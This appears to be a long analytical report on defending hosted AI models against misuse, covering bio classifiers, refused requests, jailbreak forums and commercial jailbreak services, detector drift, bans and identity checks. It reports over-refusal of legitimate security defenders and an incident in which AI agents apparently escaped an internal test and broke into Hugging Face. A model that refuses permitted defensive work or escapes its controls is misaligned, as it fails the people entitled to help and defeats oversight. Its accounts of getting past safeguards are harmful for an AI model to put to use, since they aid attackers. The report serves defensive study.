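In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of its weakest. Anthropic judges that they gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, far less than a stronger model could have given. The classifiers reduced the uplift, but the researcher kept working. An expert with a laboratory and virus samples does not depend on a chatbot, so any filter may only be able to make the help slower and worse.

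The filters did not stop the other three projects. In the third case, a user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Claude supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. Because the application was explicitly about weakening a virus, the classifier did not block the work. In the fourth case, a researcher built an atlas of venom components and a system for optimising them. Painkillers were a stated goal, but the atlas also covered molecules that paralyse. In the fifth case, a researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions vague in progress reports.

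Anthropic says its classifier let the work proceed by design in the last two cases. The classifier is meant to keep novices from getting known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these users were experts working on new compounds. Widening it to cover their work would also have blocked research on medicines. For instance, knowing which genes help a virus evade immunity is equally useful for weakening the virus and for strengthening it.

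Anthropic adds that skilled actors can describe their work in plausible terms, and that some scientists may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive science, so even a filter that could detect a user's true intent would have cleared them. Anthropic concludes that no classifier in this field can both allow the benefit and prevent the harm. It wants to offer its strongest biological capabilities only through trusted access, to users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

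Anthropic is the only source for these cases. Its investigators had full conversations and account records, yet they do not say whether the scientists meant harm, which strongly supports its conclusion. They banned the accounts in the fourth and fifth cases for evading regional restrictions. If people with that much evidence could not determine intent, a classifier given only one exchange has little chance of doing so. Knowing a user's institution will not always reveal intent either. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

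### The refused campaign against Japan's prime minister

The biology classifiers limit access to skills that few people have. Refusals are tested differently when the user already has a plan and a staff. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked for help with a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and who became Japan's first female prime minister. The model refused to help with the plan.

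At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The operation had launched a set of hashtags, according to the report, and OpenAI found one of them in use on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

The refusal withheld little, because the user already had a plan with six elements and wanted advice on refining it. The status report followed five of those elements. Any delay lasted about two weeks at most, and OpenAI's account does not show that anybody waited for the model. The user also wrote of 300 operators in one province and of experiments with open models run locally, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm those claims, but if they are true, the organisation had other ways to edit a plan.

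The campaign reached almost nobody. The most-viewed meme that OpenAI found on Pixiv had 108 views, and no version of its YouTube video had more than four. Another case in the same report suggests that the refusal was not the main reason. A user linked to the Russian network Rybar had ChatGPT write seven social media posts from one prompt, and six appeared on X under different accounts. One posted by an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while one posted by an account with 827 followers got 57. OpenAI concludes that audience size probably mattered more than the text, which suggests that refusing to write text for an operation without an audience changes little.

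OpenAI learned about the operation mostly from the requests the model fulfilled. The user kept returning to have status reports edited, and those reports gave investigators names, hashtags and tactics that they could check against public posts. If the model had refused every request, the user might have left sooner, leaving investigators without that evidence. But the model also improved the reports for a harassment campaign it had refused to plan, because editing a report looks like office work. The refusal would have been a greater obstacle to a lone activist with the same aim but no staff or plan.

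### Whether safety can be a property of a model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described the general problem in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that whether a use is harmful usually depends on its context, and that the user controls how much of that context the model receives. The model therefore lacks the information it would need to decide correctly, and better training cannot supply it.

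Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing. A phishing email may tell someone that a deadline is near and ask her to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never sees. The email reads like any other, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. The same holds for disinformation, because a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading frame himself. They conclude that the main defences against misuse must sit outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of dangerous links.

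They allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They first listed intimate images made without consent too, but withdrew that exception after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person shown has consented. They still think refusing all nude images can be a worthwhile tradeoff, unlike refusing all emails.

That correction weakens the inference that, because a model cannot recognise intent, the defence must lie elsewhere. A model does not need to recognise intent if refusing everyone does little enough harm, as the arithmetic on blocking showed. Cullen O'Keefe's May 2024 reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its setting. Few honest people need answers to the weapons questions that Anthropic's classifier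 covers, and the possible damage is enormous. The opposite is true of the holiday-house contract, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right about that case.

### What a refusal costs a novice and an expert

A refusal can take away only the uplift that an answer would have given. For novices, this may be a lot. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, finds that current systems are up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor remarked in 2024 that the relevant biology was readily available online, but that point looks weaker after the trial in which AI roughly tripled novices' accuracy on computer-based problems. Yet in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, novices did no better on the core tasks with AI than without it, so a filter would have withheld little help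 from them.

Novices are also more likely to trigger a filter. Someone who doesn't know the field tends to ask for the harmful thing itself, while an expert can ask the ordinary technical questions that lead there. Anthropic treats open malice as a sign that an actor is not very sophisticated. Still, plain requests often work where providers have set no firm rule. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain and Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT gave substantive guidance on 33 of 55 plain requests for surveillance help. Hussain and Vincent chose the requests to cover many kinds of surveillance, so the result does not measure how often ChatGPT helps with such requests in general.

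Refusals also raise the price of getting an answer, though by how much varies greatly between providers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably defeat the safeguards of four leading models. Two models withstood every attack, with no general method found below an estimated $14,000. The other two could each be defeated for less than $300. An attacker who doesn't care which model he uses faces only the lower price, so one provider's strong safeguards fully protect the public only where its model can do something the others can't. Comparing providers is still hard because there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work, as GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out.

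Money and skill can substitute for each other in getting past a filter. A state programme can spend more or do without the model, and a skilled criminal can find the cheapest way around the filter. A novice acting on impulse may give up at the first refusal, so he is the person a filter is most likely to stop.

A blocked request can also expose the person who sent it. In the chikungunya case, a block led Anthropic to a platform it might otherwise have missed. Narayanan and Kapoor regard later investigation as far easier than refusal, because an analyst can examine hundreds of queries from one account and the attack that followed. A filter used this way only has to flag exchanges that deserve a closer look, without judging intent correctly, but the provider needs people to review them.

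### Defenders turned away

People who investigate attacks have to handle the same commands and malware as attackers. Every request in Campbell and colleagues' collection came from a legitimate defender, and the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening systems against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. These figures count vague, evasive advice as refusal, so they overstate how often a model flatly declined.

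Claiming permission did not help the students. Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that did not. Students may have mentioned it mainly when asking for something sensitive, which would explain part of the gap. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat the claim as suspicious because attackers make it too. This is reasonable, since a model cannot check the claim, but it means an honest defender cannot prove that she has permission just by saying so.

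In July 2026, this problem arose during a real break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent had entered its systems, and investigators had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent these to leading models run by outside providers, whose safeguards blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours a job that usually takes days. This also kept the attacker's data and the exposed credentials inside the company. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a local model ready before they need it.

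Commentators used the incident to argue that safeguards restrict defenders but not attackers. It is weaker evidence for the point about attackers, because the intruder was not a criminal. OpenAI later disclosed that the agent consisted of its own models, which had escaped from an internal test run with reduced refusals, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. Vectra AI's *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI has since given Hugging Face trusted access.

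Expertise also matters for defenders. Hugging Face had the staff and hardware to switch models during an emergency. *The safety penalty*, from Cisco's security research group Talos, warns that buying the necessary processors can take months and that most security teams lack the specialists to run a model. A hospital or small town under attack would more likely have to accept the model's refusal.

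### Models that anyone can download

Attackers can also switch to an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did to save its investigation. A provider that hosts a model can add classifiers and replace them when they fail. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it without the provider's classifiers and can also remove its refusal training. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), published in West Point's terrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, discusses models altered in this way as a problem for counterterrorism.

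For much ordinary crime, a small model may be enough. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) estimated the computing power needed to repeat past campaigns of disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and faked images with small open models. Ten older data-centre chips, available second-hand for a few thousand dollars, would cover the highest estimate. Puri assessed whether the hardware could produce enough material but did not test whether the material would fool anyone. He acknowledges that models this small are not fully proven at such tasks, but expects they soon will be.

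Open models shrink D, the extra damage that an answer makes possible. If an open model writes an equally good phishing email, a hosted model's refusal prevents almost no damage, while its false alarms still inconvenience honest users. Novices keep a small disadvantage because they have to find a suitable model and get it running, which takes an expert, or a group with one technically able member, an afternoon.

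Refusals still matter when the hosted model is much better than the alternatives. The bird flu researcher fell back on weaker models and got weaker help. An open model would have helped him as much only if it had matched the ones that Anthropic guards. The best open models trail the leading closed ones by months rather than years, so guarding a particular skill does not keep it out of reach for long. How much a few months' delay helps depends on the threat. A software company can often repair a flaw in that time, so a refusal to help exploit it may protect people permanently. Developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer, and the instructions for making a virus do not go out of date.

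## Jailbreak communities: how people pool their attempts

When a model refuses a novice's request, he can look for a jailbreak on a forum where other people post the ones they have found. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its refusal training was meant to prevent. Such forums have existed almost since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A forum can give a hybrid actor a skill that neither the person nor the model had, though it is not itself a hybrid actor, because its members want many different things.

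### The first year

Much of what researchers know about early jailbreak communities comes from *Do Anything Now*, a 2023 paper by Shen, Chen and colleagues. They searched Reddit forums, Discord servers (groups of chat rooms that people join by invitation), websites that collect prompts, and two public datasets, and collected 1,405 jailbreaks posted between December 2022 and December 2023.

Later papers often cite this work for its count of 131 "jailbreak communities". Each community is a cluster of near-copies rather than a group of people, and an algorithm found these clusters by comparing the wording of 1,405 texts. The texts came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared a jailbreak only once. Only 28 accounts kept sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The busiest posted 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly moved on to new models as they came out.

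Most members of the Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak only read. Shen and colleagues found jailbreaks there from 183 accounts, just over 1% of the roughly 13,500 members at the time. Membership is therefore a poor measure of how many people are searching for flaws, but a better measure of how many can use one once somebody finds it.

### How material outlives its authors

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes how members of JailbreakChat, a website devoted to jailbreaking, ranked each other's entries. Anyone could submit an entry, which went online after a brief check. Members voted entries up if they worked and down if they didn't, and the site put the most popular at the top. People could change their votes at any time, so an entry that stopped working could sink down the list without anybody deleting it. Comments served the same purpose on other platforms, where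 members often argued about whether a post worked.

Most jailbreaks disappeared quickly. In about nine clusters out of ten, an average of two accounts shared the texts over 42 days. The few large clusters involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days on average, probably because people copy what works and then adapt it. Once a jailbreak has spread this way, it hardly matters if the original author leaves. JailbreakChat is no longer maintained, but the Internet Archive kept copies of its pages, including the votes.

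New jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the prompt websites about 23 days later. Some Discord members asked others not to repost them in public, to avoid detection, and one cluster took 142 days to reach Reddit from Discord. Their caution made sense because providers are most likely to notice and fix the jailbreaks that everyone uses. When Shen and colleagues tried their collection on the version of ChatGPT released in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks worked less than 10% of the time, although the new protection was easy to undo. In the spring of 2026, Hussain and Vincent found that ChatGPT frequently refused the best-known old phrases.

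### After the bans

By December 2025, r/ChatGPTJailbreak had more than 229,000 members, about 17 times as many as in 2023. Reddit then banned it without warning under a rule against interfering with the normal use of the site (PiunikaWeb, 2025).

Members had also used the forum to make sexualised images of real women. WIRED's *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* reports that one user posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked for someone to replace her clothes with a bikini, and another replied with a deepfake. Reddit removed both posts after WIRED asked about them. It is unclear whether the posts led to the ban, since the rule Reddit cited concerns something else. According to The Star (2025), WIRED's limited tests found that basic requests in English could still produce such images, so the person who made the deepfake may have needed willingness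 more than skill.

Other platforms tightened their rules at about the same time. X changed its terms to forbid jailbreaking from 15 January 2026, and PiunikaWeb reported that GitHub, a site for sharing code, was removing collections of jailbreaks. Displaced Reddit members moved to Discord and to decentralised platforms, where no single company can close a forum. At least one other group used Telegram. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* quotes the journalist Emanuel Maiberg on this group, whose members shared ways around the safeguards of Grok, X's chatbot, and used these methods mostly to make abusive images of women.

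Discord was an important source of new jailbreaks even before the Reddit ban. *PromptTrend* (2025), which describes a system for monitoring these forums, reports that 42.9% of the jailbreaks it collected appeared first on Discord. The ban probably made it harder for newcomers to discover the hobby by chance. It also sent committed members to places that are harder for providers and researchers to monitor.

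### Why a crowd differs from a tester

Suppose a model has a flaw that one try in 10,000 would expose. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n tries find the flaw at least once is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a particular jailbreak, a tester who makes 500 tries before release has about a 5% chance of finding it. If 2,000 forum members make ten tries each after release, their 20,000 tries have about an 86% chance of finding it. To match that with 500 tries, the tester would have to be about 40 times as likely to succeed with each one.

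Sharing matters as much as the size of the crowd. On average, the crowd's 20,000 tries produce two successes, so if nobody shared, only about two members would have a working jailbreak. Once one of them posts it, all 2,000 members and anyone else who reads the forum can copy it, even if they have no skill at jailbreaking.

Real crowds are less efficient because members copy one another. If only 2,000 of the 20,000 tries are really different, the chance of finding the flaw drops to about 18%. Providers can also automate their testing and make far more than 500 tries. But testers have a harder job because they need to find every flaw, while the forum needs only one. If the model has ten flaws, each as hard to find as the first, a team that makes 20,000 tries will find all ten only about 23% of the time.

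Extensive testing of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not settle the matter either. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), government bodies, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, one that works for a very broad range of requests. In June 2026, days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, and the company temporarily disabled the model for every customer.

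Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards. The demonstration it reviewed turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The statement doesn't identify who discovered the method, so the episode doesn't prove that a crowd beat the testers. It does show that a model can pass thousands of hours of testing and still have a narrow gap. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

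### Why people do it

Most people who try to get around a refusal are probably not criminals. Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least weekly in the summer of 2024 for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025). Just over a quarter had tried to get around a refusal, or about two-thirds of those who had been refused.

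Their reasons were almost evenly split between entertainment (121 people), exploring the system's limits (129) and wanting specific information (120), and some gave more than one. One participant was writing a book and needed a gory scene. Another said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Grosse and Ebert doubt that "jailbreaking" is the right word for most of this and suggest "exploring a new technology" instead. However, their definition is broad enough to include someone who simply argues with the chatbot, and people may not admit to worse motives in a survey. Most of these users could have done this without visiting a jailbreak forum.

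Sex is another motive. 404 Media described a community around Chub.ai, a site where people upload chatbot characters for erotic role-play and can run them on commercial models. An adult who wants an explicit story about an invented character harms nobody, but he may use the same jailbreak as people making images of real women. Once someone posts a jailbreak on a forum, they can't control who uses it.

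Security researchers look for flaws so that providers can fix them, and some do it for money. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a competition with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models.

People also use jailbreaks for political ends. In *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (Day, Jezierska and Woodgate, 2026), three researchers at the University of Bristol defend people who trick suspected propaganda accounts into revealing that software runs them. Their example is a widely shared but unverified screenshot of an apparently pro-Russian account answering a stranger with a cupcake recipe. They call the tactic a nonviolent way to calm conflict, since a person wrongly suspected suffers only some confusion. They have not measured whether it works, and they concede that a bot that resists the trick may look more human than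 before.

### What ordinary attempts look like

In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) examined 2.2 million real conversations with chatbots. They counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if software rated the user's messages as toxic, and as a success if the reply was toxic too. By that measure, about 5% of the conversations were attempts, and about a third of those succeeded.

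Creo and colleagues found that jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary chat, with negligible differences on nearly all measures, such as vocabulary and readability. In the data they could track over time, the toxicity and complexity of users' messages stayed about the same. The models' replies became less toxic in June 2023, probably because of an update, and mostly stayed that way. Creo and colleagues conclude that there is no endless arms race with everyday users, though they worry that academics could upset the balance by publishing more sophisticated methods.

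That is reassuring about ordinary users but not about determined ones. This definition counts swearing at a chatbot and getting sworn at in return as a jailbreak, but treats a polite request for a fraudulent contract as normal conversation. The result also seems at odds with the forum data, where jailbreaks were about one and a half times as long as other shared prompts and kept getting longer. Both can be true if a few enthusiasts write the elaborate jailbreaks and most people improvise. The forums matter because they let everyone else paste in the enthusiasts' work.

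### How detectors fall behind and catch up

A classifier that detects jailbreaks learns from past examples, so it gets worse as forum users develop new ones. Piet and colleagues measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

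They then had a detector label each week's new requests as harmful or harmless, added those labels to its training data as if they were correct, and retrained it. This reduced the share of harmful requests it missed from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms on only one harmless request in a thousand, and worked as well as labelling every request by hand. The method works because community members mostly adapt existing jailbreaks, so each week's jailbreaks resemble the previous week's and are easier to recognise.

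A completely new kind of jailbreak breaks that chain, so Piet and colleagues built a second system that checks whether a suspicious text makes a model answer questions already known to be harmful. It missed more attacks overall (4.1%) and raised more false alarms than the first system, but it caught some new attacks that the first one missed. They suggest using it to alert human analysts.

These results probably overstate how well the detector works. The data are from 2023, and many of the examples come from a public website, weighted by their popularity there. Material that a private group kept to itself would be missing. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector, but forum members will soon start looking for the reason if the jailbreaks they share suddenly stop working.

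### From hobby to business

A working jailbreak is worth money to people who can't find one themselves. By late 2023, Shen and colleagues had seen users package jailbreaks with models and offer them as a service on websites. The best-documented business of this kind is a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into three groups. "Creators" built tools to get around safeguards. "Providers" adapted those tools and supplied them to customers, often at several levels of service and price. "Users" made the forbidden content, much of it non-consensual sexual images of celebrities. The network got into the AI services with credentials stolen from the services' customers, and it gave its own customers detailed instructions. Because the groups divided the work, a user needed only to want an image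 and be able to pay for it.

In December 2024, Microsoft filed suit in Virginia against ten unidentified people. In February 2025, it named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft described them in its announcement as the primary developers of the tools, but its chart of the network lists only one as a creator and the other three as providers, which suggests that making and selling the tools overlapped. The claims about the defendants' roles are Microsoft's allegations in a civil case.

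Similar businesses kept appearing in 2026. In July, Mascellino reported in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (2026) that a Russian-speaking actor known as Trim had built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. Antipov reported in *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* (2026) that a criminal community then began testing and spreading Trim's method. In August, Todd reported in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that Kriminal.ai resold jailbroken access to Grok. The service advertised on the open web, appeared in Google search results and offered five price levels.

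In September, Markovic (2026) reported in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* that a service called Luciferus had gone on sale on a hacking forum as an alternative to jailbreaking. The security company Sophos found that Luciferus could generate malware. Criminals who subscribe to an uncensored model no longer depend on a flaw that a provider might soon fix.

### Bounties, surveillance, fixes and lawsuits

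Providers can try paying people to find jailbreaks and report them. Contests such as Gray Swan's attract thousands of varied attempts and give the successful ones to the defender. Companies already pay well for other kinds of flaw. OpenAI's bug bounty programme now offers up to $172,000 for an exceptional critical finding, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026), though a jailbreak may not qualify. Money appeals to researchers and people who enjoy the puzzle, but much less to someone who wants to keep using a jailbreak, since reporting it means losing it. A seller with monthly subscribers may also earn more by not reporting it.

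Watching the forums costs less, but most of the material collected is useless. In *PromptTrend*'s tests, attacks using material from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time, those from Reddit 2.1%, and those from GitHub 1.3%. A provider therefore has to test what it finds before acting on it. It also has to watch the chat rooms, because members have already refined a jailbreak by the time it reaches a formal collection. In 2023, a provider that caught a new jailbreak on Reddit or Discord typically had about three weeks before the jailbreak reached the websites. Fast fixes are most valuable in that period, and weekly retraining is quick enough to provide them. Neither measure does much about a group that keeps its discoveries private.

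Lawsuits work best against businesses, which have websites to seize and operators to name. A court order let Microsoft take over a site that the network relied on. Members then speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Others posted the lawyers' personal details and photographs online. The reaction suggests that the members were frightened, and Microsoft considers it proof of a powerful deterrent, but Trim and Kriminal.ai were in business a year and a half later. A lawsuit also reaches few customers. One email to the lawyers claimed, without proof, that a single service in the network had more than 3,500 users, but Microsoft has named four people.

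## Usage policies, bans and identity checks: rules attached to an account

The usage policies that users accept when they sign up let the provider of a hosted model ban someone who keeps trying jailbreaks. These policies can also cover things a filter can't detect, such as what a person intends and what they do after the conversation ends. But the provider can enforce those rules only if it finds out about the violation.

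Such rules are older than chatbots. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) compares them with public libraries' rules against printing untraceable guns on the library's 3D printers. At first, OpenAI also checked developers in advance and made them register their applications. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI dropped this requirement in November 2022, the month it released ChatGPT, and switched to monitoring for violations.

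### What two providers forbid

The holiday-house fraud breaks both Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules. OpenAI bans "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" in one line. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, has a longer list, including phishing sites, forged documents, false professional credentials and schemes that exploit people because of their age, disability or finances. The longer list gives reviewers more examples to compare a case with, but neither policy helps a reviewer who sees only an ordinary rental contract.

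Anthropic also requires public-facing chatbots and agents to disclose that they are AI, which could help expose the fraud. If the fraudster's agent introduces itself to customers as Maria from the booking desk, a reviewer can notice the lie without knowing whether the house exists. The lie alone doesn't prove fraud, because the makers of role-play apps also tell models to stay in character.

Both companies' rules on hacking depend on whether the user has permission. Anthropic forbids looking for or exploiting weaknesses in a system without its owner's authorisation, but exempts security research that the owner has approved. OpenAI bans breaking into other people's systems, including through "malicious or abusive cyber activity". Permission is a sensible test, since attackers and defenders use the same techniques. But the system's owner gives that permission to the tester, and the provider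 usually has only the tester's word for it.

Deployers have extra duties. Anthropic holds them responsible for everything their agents do through tools and browsers. In eleven areas, including credit, housing and employment, it also requires a qualified person to review the model's advice or decision before it affects anyone. OpenAI similarly bans automating high-stakes actions without human review. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* also makes developers responsible for their users' compliance with the law. These duties protect the public when a letting agency is careless, but not when it is fraudulent, because the human reviewer is then committing the fraud.

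The two companies differ more on passing access to others. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required advance approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models, restoring part of the checking it gave up in 2022. Anthropic bans resale through unauthorised channels. It also forbids people to return after a ban, coordinate several accounts to avoid detection or use Claude from countries it doesn't serve. A provider can often prove breaches of these rules from its own records, without knowing what the user intends. Anthropic closed the accounts of the venom and toxin researchers for such breaches, although it could not determine their intent.

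Providers also rewrite their rules when they discover new kinds of misuse. Anthropic found propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and news sites, according to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). Its earlier policy already banned this, but in separate clauses on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new version has a single section on deceptive campaigns, which also forbids building tools for them. A programmer who builds such tools therefore breaks the policy even without posting anything.

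### From a flag to a ban

Anthropic finds violations through automated systems and human investigators. If it suspects one, it can warn the user, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close their account. It does not treat a blocked request as a violation in itself.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, explain how Anthropic ranks the people it has caught. They summarised the activity of 832 banned accounts, matched it to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of three parts: the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. They add the parts because multiplying them would make the score zero whenever one part was zero. An account that has produced working malware but has no known victim therefore still gets attention.

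The number of techniques was a poor guide to risk. An espionage group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 had a risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The group stood out because its scaffolding let the model carry out many stages of an attack in sequence. A reviewer who judged each request separately could easily have missed that sequence. The study covers only accounts that Anthropic had already caught, so it can't show how many similar groups went unnoticed.

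Tips from outsiders sometimes prompt an investigation. Anthropic traced a propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. After banning someone, Anthropic often trains its detectors to recognise the same behaviour, so that it can find the person again under another name. Both companies let users appeal against a ban.

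### How bans add to refusals

In an invented example, a user keeps asking a model for something it should refuse. Each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each refused attempt leads to a ban with probability b. A refusal without a ban leaves him where he started, so what matters is whether a success or a ban comes first. The chance that he succeeds before he is banned is

P = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95b)

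With k accounts, his chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − P)^k. He needs 1/P accounts on average, which equals 1 + 19b.

| | No bans (b = 0) | b = 0.1 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with one account | 100% | 34% | 10% |
| Chance of success with five accounts | 100% | 88% | 39% |
| Average number of accounts needed | 1 | 2.9 | 10.5 |

A filter that stops 95% of attempts only delays a patient user who can keep trying. Adding bans can stop them, but much of that protection disappears if they can open new accounts.

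The price of an account therefore matters as much as the filter. At b = 0.5, he needs 10.5 accounts on average, which cost him $21 in total at $2 each and $1,050 at $100 each. Doubling the price of an account doubles his total cost, and halving his success rate to 2.5% nearly doubles it, because he then needs 20.5 accounts. His chances would be better if he learned from refusals and worse if the provider linked his accounts, but the example assumes that neither happens.

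Providers can't simply raise the chance that a refusal leads to a ban, because models refuse honest people too. In Campbell and colleagues' collection, models refused 12.2% of requests from legitimate network defenders. If each refusal carried a 10% risk of a ban, a defender who made 100 such requests would have about a 71% chance of losing her account. This is a good reason not to count a refused request as a violation, and to have a person review an account before closing it.

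Anthropic's cases suggest that new accounts have been easy to get for people with some organisation behind them. After Anthropic shut down the platform that served virologists, the operator returned within days and was soon using subscriptions under new identities. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news. Anthropic also accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train its own models on them. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. Alibaba is a competitor and far richer than most criminals, but Anthropic found that the same resale networks often serve many customers.

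A ban hinders someone who needs the model every day more than someone who needs one answer. The holiday-house fraudster gets few refusals, so the arithmetic hardly applies to him. But if a victim complained and the provider closed his account in the second week, he would have to answer the remaining enquiries himself or set up another agent.

### When the account is not the actor

The calculation also assumes that each account belongs to one person, but a relay lets many people use the same account. Anthropic found the orthopoxvirus grant application in an account that looked like a single user's but served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Together, those customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

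A relay therefore hides one customer's project among everybody else's work. It can also make harmless customers look suspicious, because their requests appear beside that customer's. A ban cuts off every customer, but any of them can look for another relay. Anthropic tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can act against the whole network.

Stolen keys cause a different problem. An API key is a secret code that lets a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks, using only stolen keys to access AI models. He broke into at least 14 of his 42 targets and took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions.

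The hacktivist used stolen keys, so his requests were recorded under their owners' accounts, mixed with the owners' own. A check of account histories would have found ordinary customers. A ban would have punished the victims of the theft, and the hacktivist could have switched to another key. In such a case, the provider needs to recognise that two actors are using one account, cancel the stolen key and help its owner.

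Some people don't know whose model they are using. Anthropic reports that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days. One customer, whom Anthropic considers likely to be linked to the Chinese military, asked what he thought was Kimi to analyse camera footage of one person's movements. Anthropic bans such surveillance, but this user had no Claude account for it to close and no reason to think its rules applied to him. Anthropic is the only source for this report, and Moonshot is its rival, but any hidden intermediary would create the same problem.

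Relay customers can also become victims. One group advertised cheap access to Claude but connected buyers to another model. It also stole the buyers' Anthropic login details and sold them to other resellers.

### Identity checks

An identity check makes it harder for a banned person to get a new account, because he can't open one in his own name. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users must show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic asks for identification before it gives access to certain capabilities and during routine checks. It can also require identification when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* describes a similar practice and allows no exceptions.

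Checking only suspicious accounts spares most users the trouble, but someone who arouses no suspicion never has to show a document. The holiday-house fraudster probably wouldn't be asked for one, and if he were, he would pass because he has a valid passport. The check would confirm his identity without showing whether the house exists. It would still make it harder for him to come back after a ban, and it would give investigators a name to start from.

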